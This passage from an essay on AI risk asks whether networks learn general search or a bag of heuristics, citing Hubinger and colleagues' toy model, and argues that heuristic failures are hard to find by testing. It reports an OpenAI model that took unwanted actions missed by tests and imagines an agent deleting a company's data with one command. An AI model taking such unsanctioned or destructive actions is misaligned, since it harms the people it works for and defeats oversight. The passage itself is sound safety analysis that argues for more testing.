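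Hubinger and colleagues gave a reason to expect that training on many different tasks would favour optimisers. In their toy model, training has a fixed amount of effort $P$ to spend on $N$ kinds of task. It spends $x$ on a general search procedure, which is worth $f(x)$ on every task, and divides the rest among heuristics for the separate tasks. The best choice is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - x}{N} + f(x)\right].$$

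Suppose, for illustration, that $P = 100$ and $f(x) = \sqrt{x}$. With two kinds of task, 1% of training effort should go to search. With ten, 25% should, and with twenty or more, all of it should. Language models face far more than twenty kinds of task. But this calculation assumes that a heuristic for one task is useless for the others, and Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same addition features in sums, astronomical tables and citations. The pressure towards search weakens as tasks share more heuristics.

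There is also direct evidence that some networks, including the Sokoban network, learn something like search. It is less clear whether the Sokoban network represents an objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Nobody has shown that a frontier language model contains a similar procedure, but the studies of arithmetic neurons were not designed to detect one and could not have ruled it out.

Written reasoning makes the question even harder, because a circuit study of a single token would miss a search that takes place in the text. Search takes time, which is one reason a network that must answer at once might rely on heuristics. A reasoning model, however, can write down a goal, list several plans, compare them and pick one. Its goal could be stable as long as the text remained available, even if no neuron represented it. In many AI agents, a user supplies the goal in the prompt.

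An AI can contribute to a catastrophe without having goals of its own. A person can supply the goal, for example by asking for help with a weapon, and an automated system in charge of something important can do great damage by mistake.

### Failures that are hard to predict

If AI systems do run on heuristics, their failures may be especially hard to find in advance. By contrast, a tester can fully check the long-division program for recognising multiples of 6 if they know that it only repeats one step. That step takes a remainder from 0 to 5 and a digit from 0 to 9, so there are 60 combinations to check. If the step is right for all of them, the program is right for numbers of any length.

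No such shortcut exists for the bag of eight rules unless someone works out all the rules. The bag gives the wrong answer for only four numbers from 1 to 999, so a tester who tried 100 of them at random would have about a 67% chance of seeing no mistakes. The tester might then approve the program for twelve-digit numbers, where it misses almost every multiple of 6.

More tests help, but slowly. If a system passes $n$ random tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about

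$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million tests without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to inputs like those tested, and a capable agent used for new kinds of work will keep encountering different inputs.

OpenAI encountered this problem with a model it had trained to work for long periods. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and added monitoring of whole runs. It also noted that the persistence that lets such a model solve hard open problems gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI didn't trace the failures to heuristics, and a network that used general algorithms to pursue a badly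 chosen goal could have surprised its testers too.

Heuristics may be safer in one way. Because many rules overlap, a missing or mistaken one often spoils only a few answers, and others may correct it, as later layers did in Othello-GPT. A bag of heuristics might therefore tend to fail in scattered and fairly small ways, whereas an optimiser with the wrong objective could push consistently in one harmful direction. But a small mistake in the computation can have a large effect. If an agent is managing a company's servers, one wrong command can delete the company's data. Lean can reject a faulty proof, but no checker can undo that command afterwards.

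Greater capability makes this worse even if the failure rate falls. If a new model fails at a tenth of the old one's rate but people trust it with a hundred times as many decisions, there will be ten times as many failures. Some of those decisions will also be ones nobody would have given to the old model. Someone who believes AI is a bag of heuristics therefore has a reason to want more testing and supervision before people rely on it for anything dangerous.
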